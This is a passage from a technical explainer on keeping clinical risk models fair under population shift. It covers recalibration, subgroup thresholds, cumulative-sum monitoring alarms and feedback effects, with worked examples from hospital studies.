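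| STABLE | Any subgroup share within a chosen range | Features and outcomes within each subgroup | Very small on Adult for equal true positive rates, larger for demographic parity |

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, set out to reproduce Shifty. They summarize its developers as claiming that the fairness guarantee holds with high confidence, and that the model performs as well as others if it has enough training data. That condition matters for small subgroups. The earlier table gave an interval of ±16 points for two subgroups with 50 returns each. Even if the measured gap in sensitivity were zero, no method could use those patients alone to guarantee with 95% confidence that the true gap is below 10 points.

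Ehyaei and colleagues measure how far apart two populations are with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far people's features would have to move to turn one population into the other. They audit a model by searching for the largest subgroup gap in any population within a chosen distance. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 60% in each of two subgroups. In each subgroup, 5% of the patients who return have scores just below the threshold and 5% just above it, close enough for a small change in their records to move them across. In the worst case, such changes raise sensitivity to 65% in one subgroup and lower it to 55% in the other. The audit therefore reports a gap of 10 points even though the measured gap is zero.

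This worst case is useful if a new laboratory machine gives slightly different readings, but it leaves out most of the changes this section covers. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that every population in their set has the same share of each combination of subgroup and outcome as the original. A hospital where the share of older patients has risen from 10% to 50% is therefore outside the set, however large the chosen distance. This omission matters less for equalized odds, because a pure composition or prevalence shift does not change the error rates within subgroups. The guarantee for demographic parity, however, could fail if the outcome became more common in one subgroup.

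STABLE starts with 30 logistic regressions, each trained on data reweighted to a different mix. It then blends them, together with models that always predict yes or always no, so that the share flagged stays near a target level t. If δ is the average squared deviation from t over the mixes, then for any subgroup share π in the range,

$$|\text{share flagged}-t|\;\le\;\sqrt{\delta}\left(1+\frac{|\pi-\bar\pi|}{\sigma_\pi}\right)$$

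plus an allowance for sampling error, where π̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the mixes. If the typical deviation √δ is 2 points and the developer considers shares evenly from 10% to 90%, the share flagged stays within 2 points of the target in the middle of the range and within 5.5 points at the ends. The demographic parity gap cannot exceed √δ/σ, or about 9 points. If the developer considered only shares from 40% to 60%, the same typical deviation would allow a gap of 35 points, so a wide range gives a much stronger fairness guarantee.

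In every setting on Adult and COMPAS, STABLE kept the share flagged, or the true positive rate, closer to its target than the competing methods. On COMPAS, it also had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than two established methods. On Adult, all the methods were within half a point of one another in accuracy when the aim was equal true positive rates, but STABLE lost more accuracy than the others when the aim was demographic parity.

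The researchers also trained income models in California and tested them in 11 other states. STABLE again stayed closest to the target share, although the share still varied somewhat because the states differ in more than their racial mix. A variant with a worst-case objective kept the share steady but far from the target. On COMPAS, the least unfair model from this variant was perfectly fair by this measure only because it gave everyone the same prediction, which made it useless for making decisions.

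For readmission, it would be better to use the version that keeps the true positive rate steady, so that the share of returning patients who get help does not depend on the mix. Flagging a steady share of patients would make nurse visits easier to plan, but it could be the wrong aim. If older patients return more often, a hospital with more of them needs more visits, and a model that flags 30% of patients everywhere would leave more of the people at risk without help.

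## Recalibrating, resetting thresholds and monitoring after deployment

No training method can prepare a model for every change, so a hospital usually has to correct the model once it has some outcome data from its own patients. The easiest correction is recalibration, which adjusts the scores without retraining the model. But a correction fitted to all patients together can make the scores accurate on average and still leave the gap between subgroups unchanged, or even widen it.

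### Recalibration by intercept and slope

Recalibration adjusts the log odds of each score. If s is the old score and s′ the new one,

$$\log\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\alpha+\beta\,\log\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The intercept α raises or lowers every score. The slope β spreads the scores out if it is above 1 and pulls them together if it is below 1. An analyst finds both by fitting a logistic regression to recent outcomes. If the model is already perfectly calibrated, the fit gives α = 0 and β = 1.

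Suppose a model gives 800 patients a score of 10% and 200 patients a score of 50%. It predicts that 180 patients will return, but only 130 do.

| Old score | Share who returned | New score, intercept only | New score, intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (800 patients) | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 50% (200 patients) | 25% | 39% | 25% |
| Predicted returns | 130 observed | 130 | 130 |

Changing only the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by 0.63. This corrects the total, but the scores are still too low for one set of patients and too high for the other. Changing both the intercept and the slope (α = −1.1 and β = 0.5) corrects every score. The fit is exact only because this model gives just two scores.

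Now suppose the 200 patients with a score of 50% include 100 younger and 100 older patients, and that 15 of the younger and 35 of the older patients return. The shared recalibration gives everyone 25%, which is 10 points too high for the younger patients and 10 points too low for the older. Fitting the correction separately by age group gives 15% and 35%, but requires enough outcomes in each subgroup and makes the model group-aware. If a subgroup has few outcomes, the analyst can use one slope for everyone and let only the intercept differ by group.

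### A malnutrition model in New York

The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York have used a model called MUST-Plus since 2020 to predict which inpatients are malnourished. Dietitians use its scores to decide whom to see first. Liou, Scott and colleagues found in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024) that the scores had become much too high. They fitted a new intercept and slope to about 50,000 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022, and tested the result on 17,278 patients from 2023.

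| | Black patients, before | Black patients, after | White patients, before | White patients, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration intercept | −1.07 | 0.00 | −1.17 | −0.15 |
| Calibration slope | 1.43 | 0.91 | 1.29 | 0.82 |
| Average error in predicted risk | 17 points | 1 point | 20 points | 2 points |
| Observed risk at a score of 50%, from the intercept | 26% | 50% | 24% | 46% |

Recalibration removed most of the error for both groups, but calibration, as measured by slope and intercept, still differed significantly between Black and White patients. The difference in slopes fell from 0.14 to 0.09, while the difference in intercepts grew from 0.10 to 0.15. In practice the remaining gap is small. A score of 50% now corresponds to a risk about 4 percentage points higher for Black than for White patients, and a score of 20% corresponds to a risk of about 22% in both groups.

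Using the same recalibration for every group cannot do much better, because patients with the same old score also get the same new one. If Black and White patients with the same old score differ in risk, they will still differ in risk at the new score.

This makes the results for sex puzzling. Before recalibration, the intercept was −1.49 for women and −0.88 for men, so the model had overestimated women's risk more. Afterwards, the intercepts were −0.11 and 0. A single correction could not have narrowed the gap that much among the same patients. Either the two sets of figures describe different patients, or the researchers fitted the correction separately by sex.

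Recalibration also reduced sensitivity from 75% to 35%, and to 27% among women, which could have harmed patients. It lowered the scores, so far fewer patients reached the hospitals' thresholds of between 44% and 58%. At a malnutrition rate of 23%, the model would have flagged about 37% of patients before recalibration and 13% after. Of every 230 malnourished patients, it would have missed about 150 instead of 58.

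The model had not become worse at distinguishing malnourished patients from others. Across all patients, an old score of 50% corresponded to an observed risk of about 24%, so a threshold near 24% after recalibration would flag roughly the same people as a threshold of 50% did before. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to review the threshold at the same time.

### New thresholds when prevalence changes

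Recalibration needs outcomes, which for a five-year risk score can take years to collect. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* offers an algorithm, TAP-GPPS, that uses only the new population's features and sensitive attributes. It assumes a pure prevalence shift within each subgroup and has three steps:

1. **Estimate the new prevalence in each subgroup.** One method runs the earlier formula for the share flagged backwards. With true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, a rise in the share flagged from 26% to 32% means that prevalence has risen from 10% to 20%. Another method starts with a guess, corrects the scores to match it, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing.
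2. **Correct the scores.** The odds of the outcome have risen from 1:9 to 1:4, so the algorithm multiplies each person's odds by 2.25. A score of 10% becomes 20%, and a score of 30% becomes 49%. This is recalibration with a separate intercept for each subgroup and a slope of 1.
3. **Choose the thresholds.** For each possible share of people to flag, the algorithm finds the threshold in each subgroup that flags exactly that share. It then picks the share with the lowest estimated error.

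The third step aims at demographic parity, since equalized odds would survive a pure prevalence shift without any adjustment.

On the Adult data, the algorithm reduced the demographic parity gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 when the share of high earners was 15% in one sex and 40% in the other. Accuracy fell from 84.6% to 82.1%. With shares of 20% and 25%, the gap fell from 14.9 points to 0.4 and accuracy fell by only half a point. On synthetic data, the demographic parity gap fell from 10.6 points to 2.0, but the equalized odds gap rose from 2.9 points to about 15, so a hospital that judges fairness by which patients its model misses would have made the model less fair.

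Most of this improvement came from the thresholds. When the researchers skipped the first two steps and used the old scores to flag an equal share of each subgroup, the gap on synthetic data was 2.3 points, almost as small as with the full procedure. Demographic parity requires only a count of the people flagged in each subgroup, so a hospital can achieve it whatever kind of shift has occurred.

The estimated prevalences and corrected scores depend much more on the assumption. Suppose prevalence is still 10%, but the new hospital records diagnoses more thoroughly, so its patients look sicker in the data. The false positive rate rises from 20% to 27%, and the share flagged rises to 32%. The algorithm again estimates that prevalence has doubled, and it multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25 even though the true risks have not changed. Nothing in the unlabelled data would reveal the mistake. Readmission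 outcomes arrive within 30 days, so it seems better to wait for them before changing any scores.

### One threshold or several

With a single threshold for all groups, people with the same score get the same decision. If the scores are calibrated in every subgroup, people with the same risk also get the same decision, though error rates can differ between groups. Group-specific thresholds can equalize the error rates, but then people with the same risk can get different decisions depending on their group.

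The earlier simulation with prevalences of 50% and 10% shows how far apart the thresholds may have to be. With a common threshold of 50%, the ideal group-aware model had a sensitivity of 84% in the higher-prevalence subgroup and 46% in the lower-prevalence one. To raise the 46% to 84%, the hospital would have to lower that subgroup's threshold to 10%. Both subgroups would then have a false positive rate of 16%, which satisfies equalized odds. But the hospital would help a patient with a 15% risk in the lower-prevalence subgroup and not a patient with a 45% risk in the other. If the attribute is race, the legal risk is also high.

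Recalibrating by subgroup is not a substitute for group-specific thresholds if the aim is equal error rates. Roy and colleagues compared the two methods across insurance groups in 48 runs of a simulated audit. Recalibration by subgroup improved calibration in 33 runs, but it narrowed the equalized odds gap in 19 and widened it in 28. Group-specific thresholds narrowed the gap in all 48, from an average of 51 points to 22. The researchers had set the thresholds to minimize this gap, so some improvement was likely, and its size depends on their simulated data.

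### Ten years of veterans' operations

Even a model that stays in one hospital system can develop new gaps in performance between groups. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, call this fairness drift. They studied 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained random forests (models that average many decision trees) on the operations from 2013, without race as an input, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They measured the models' performance by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

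The researchers followed two versions of each model and left one unchanged. For the other, a program monitored calibration across all patients and raised an alarm when it got worse. A second procedure then chose whether to keep the model as it was, change the intercept, change the intercept and slope, or fit a more flexible curve. Over the decade, this led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model.

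| Outcome and gap | Unchanged model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: accuracy, Black and White patients | Widened | Accuracy improved for both, but the gap remained |
| Readmission: accuracy, Black and White patients | Stable | Stable |
| Readmission: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Returned to near its starting size |
| Death: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia: accuracy, women and men | Widened | Widened about as much |
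| Pneumonia: calibration, women and men | Narrowed | Stable, so wider than in the unchanged model in later years |

For pneumonia, the model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients in the 2013 test data. Accuracy then fell for both groups, but faster for Black patients, so the gap presumably reversed before it widened. A one-time test in 2013 would have identified the wrong group as at risk.

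In 2013 the models were 9 to 12.5 points more accurate for women than for men, mainly because they wrongly flagged fewer women. But sensitivity was about 14 points lower for women in the readmission model and 18 points lower in the pneumonia model. A model can therefore be more accurate for women and still miss a larger share of their complications. Updating the readmission model restored its accuracy but lowered its overall sensitivity below the 2013 level, much as recalibration did in New York.

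The calibration gap between women and men narrowed for the unchanged pneumonia model because its scores got worse for men and stayed about as good for women. Updating the model improved its scores for both groups, but more for men, so the gap was larger than without updates, though few patients would prefer the unchanged model.

Women accounted for 9% of the operations, so they have little influence on an update fitted to all patients. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, and men's true risk falls to 7% while women's stays at 10%. The average risk is now 0.91 × 7% + 0.09 × 10% = 7.3%, so the update lowers everyone's score to 7.3%. The update reduces the error for men from 3 percentage points to 0.3, but it creates an error of 2.7 points for women, whose scores had been correct.

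A change that affects only women may not trigger an update. If their risk doubles to 20% while men's stays at 10%, the average rises only to 10.9%. An alarm based on the average could easily miss this, and even after an update, women's scores would be 9 percentage points too low. Before adopting an update, a hospital should therefore compare the old and new versions within each subgroup.

Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without formally correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance level of 1%. Even in this large dataset, women had fewer than 90 cases of pneumonia and 40 deaths in an average quarter, so a single quarter is weak evidence. Other racial groups were too small to include.

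### A monitoring plan

Few hospitals seem to decide in advance what would make them stop using a model for a subgroup. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends setting a minimum performance for every subgroup and blocking the tool's use in any subgroup where its performance falls below that minimum. None of the studies it covered had set one. The review also recommends repeating subgroup audits at fixed intervals, tracking how often staff override the tool for different patients, and naming one person accountable for the audit.

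For the readmission model, a plan might look like this:

| What to measure in each subgroup | How often | What triggers action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of discharges, missing data and share flagged | Weekly | A change outside the normal weekly range | The data team looks for coding or software changes |
| Predicted and observed returns | Monthly, once 30 days have passed | A cumulative-sum alarm | An analyst finds the cause and proposes a correction |
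| Sensitivity and false positive rate, with intervals | Every six months, using the past year's patients | Sensitivity below the agreed minimum | A clinical committee changes the threshold or suspends the model |
| Flags that staff override, and nurse visits that patients receive | Every three months | Flagged patients in one subgroup get fewer visits | The head of discharge planning |

The intervals reflect how quickly evidence builds up. In a subgroup with 50 returns a year, a sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of ±11 points, as calculated earlier, and with only six months of data it would be ±16. Comparing predicted with observed returns uses every patient in the subgroup, including those who did not return, so it can give an earlier warning.

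The subgroups should include age groups. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* examined a mortality model with data on 143,049 patients at seven hospitals in the Toronto area and found that performance varied by age but not by sex.

A planned trial in Oman has unusually specific rules about who responds to disparities in a model's performance. The model will predict whether children with type 1 diabetes will keep using a glucose monitor. According to the protocol, *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a committee will review performance by sex, age, region and type of insulin treatment every six months. If it finds a meaningful disparity, the team will stop using the predictions for that subgroup while it recalibrates the model, and the committee will advise on whether to resume. The protocol also requires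 that a plan for withdrawing the tool altogether be in place before any wider use.

If nurse visits depend on a readmission model's score, suspending the model for one subgroup could leave those patients without follow-up. The hospital needs a substitute ready, such as a nurse's own assessment, to use while the analyst works on the model.

### Cumulative-sum alarms

A gap that widens slowly may never look alarming in any single quarter. A cumulative-sum alarm adds up small excesses until they become too large to put down to chance. If S is the latest gap, μ₀ its normal level and κ an allowance for random variation, the running total is

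$$C_t=\max\big(0,\;C_{t-1}+(S_t-\mu_0)-\kappa\big)$$

and the alarm sounds when C reaches a threshold h. Suppose the sensitivity gap between two subgroups is normally 5 points, the allowance is 1 point and the threshold is 8.

| Quarter | Gap | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 + 2 − 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 − 1 − 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 + 4 − 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 + 3 − 1 | 5 |
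| 6 | 10 | 5 + 5 − 1 | 9 (alarm) |

The total cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not delay the response to a later problem. With a threshold of 4, the alarm would have sounded a quarter earlier, but two moderately bad quarters in a row could then set it off by chance.

Roy and colleagues measured this trade-off in their simulated data. They tracked the equalized odds gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance, in batches of 1,200 patients. After 20 batches, they made the model miss more of the disadvantaged patients. They set the alarm threshold at 4, 6 or 8 times the standard deviation of the gap during a baseline period.

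| Threshold | Shifts detected, out of 48 | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average interval between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 batches |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 batches |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 batches |

At a hospital with 5,000 discharges a year, a batch takes about three months to fill. The middle setting would detect a shift after about seven months on average and give a false alarm about once every five years. If the hospital monitored ten gaps this way, it would have a false alarm roughly every six months, which a small team could probably investigate. The average delays leave out shifts that the alarm never detected, so they are too low.

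The population affected the alarm's errors more than the choice of threshold did. Roy and colleagues generated three sets of patients for each disease. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from one set, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The set with the missed shifts had the most variable gaps during the baseline period, so the rule gave it the highest threshold, which made real changes harder to detect. A hospital should therefore decide how many false alarms it can handle, then set the threshold using its own data from a stable period rather than copy another hospital's. It should repeat both steps when its patients change.

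### When the model changes the outcome

A useful model changes the outcomes that the hospital will later use to judge it. In the earlier example of outcome shift, a follow-up programme halved the risk for younger patients with a score of 40%, and measured sensitivity fell. If the model's scores determine who enters that programme, the fall is misleading, because the returns that the programme prevented no longer count as cases that the model correctly flagged.

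An analyst who recalibrates the model on these outcomes will lower the patients' score from 40% to 20%. This is below the 25% threshold, so the patients lose their follow-up and their risk returns to 40%. The measured gaps are misleading too. If the programme helps younger patients but not older ones, the sensitivity gap between them widens, even though the model identifies high-risk patients as well as before.

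The opposite error can also occur. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that wrongly predicts that an intensive-care patient is terminally ill. Doctors move the patient to palliative care, the patient dies earlier than necessary, and the record appears to confirm the prediction. If this happened more often in one subgroup, each update would raise that subgroup's scores further.

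How much this matters depends on how often the model's warnings change what happens to patients. HealthDay (2023) reports a simulation by Akhil Vaid and colleagues, based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining. A study of CHARTwatch suggests a smaller effect. The system alerts staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto when a ward patient is at high risk of dying or needing intensive care, and unexpected deaths fell by 26% after the hospital introduced it, according to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024).

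Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive CHARTwatch alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. In the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, they assumed that alerts prevent the outcome in about 10% of the patients who would otherwise have had it. Each retraining changed the C-statistic by less than 0.02, but the effects accumulated.

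Colacci and colleagues found that removing patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the data before retraining may help, since the alert may have prevented one. This could protect the model's ranking of patients, but it would distort its probabilities. If 60 of 200 patients with alerts deteriorated, removing the other 140 would raise the deterioration rate among patients with alerts from 30% to 100%.

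Statisticians have not settled how to monitor a model under these conditions. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note much less agreement on which measures to monitor than on how to validate a model initially. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that a cumulative-sum alarm can still be valid if it tracks performance among patients with similar characteristics. In addition, either treated and untreated patients with the same records must be comparable, or any difference between them must stay constant over time, so that a change in measured performance still indicates a real change.

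The 2022 paper also finds that too much trust in a model can delay the discovery that it has deteriorated. A likely reason is that if staff treat everyone the model flags, few untreated high-risk patients are left to show whether the scores are right. The readmission team should at least record who received a nurse visit, so it can examine patients with and without visits separately. When there are too few visits for everyone above the threshold, choosing at random among patients with similar scores would give a fairer comparison without reducing the number of visits.

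A monitoring team can also check how the model changes care in each subgroup. *Evaluating sociodemographic bias in a deployed machine-learned patient deterioration model* (2025), another study of CHARTwatch, compared patients from before and after the model's introduction. The researchers calculated which earlier patients would have had alerts, so they could compare similar people. Sensitivity was broadly the same by age, sex, homelessness and type of neighbourhood. Specificity was lower for the oldest patients, who therefore had more false alarms.

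After deployment, staff recorded vital signs more often in every subgroup and used more antibiotics. Deaths among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6%, but the study found no significant change within any subgroup. The study was not randomized, and many subgroups had few deaths. The hospital also had no reliable data on race or language, so the study used neighbourhood characteristics instead.

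The largest change was in the share of homeless patients with a new code status order, which records whether a patient wants resuscitation. That share rose from 2.7% to 27.5%, with no significant change among other patients. The hospital's response to an alert includes a conversation about the goals of care, so staff may have begun having conversations that homeless patients had previously missed. But staff could also have become quicker to suggest limits on treatment for homeless patients. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read the orders and ask the patients whether the orders reflected their wishes.
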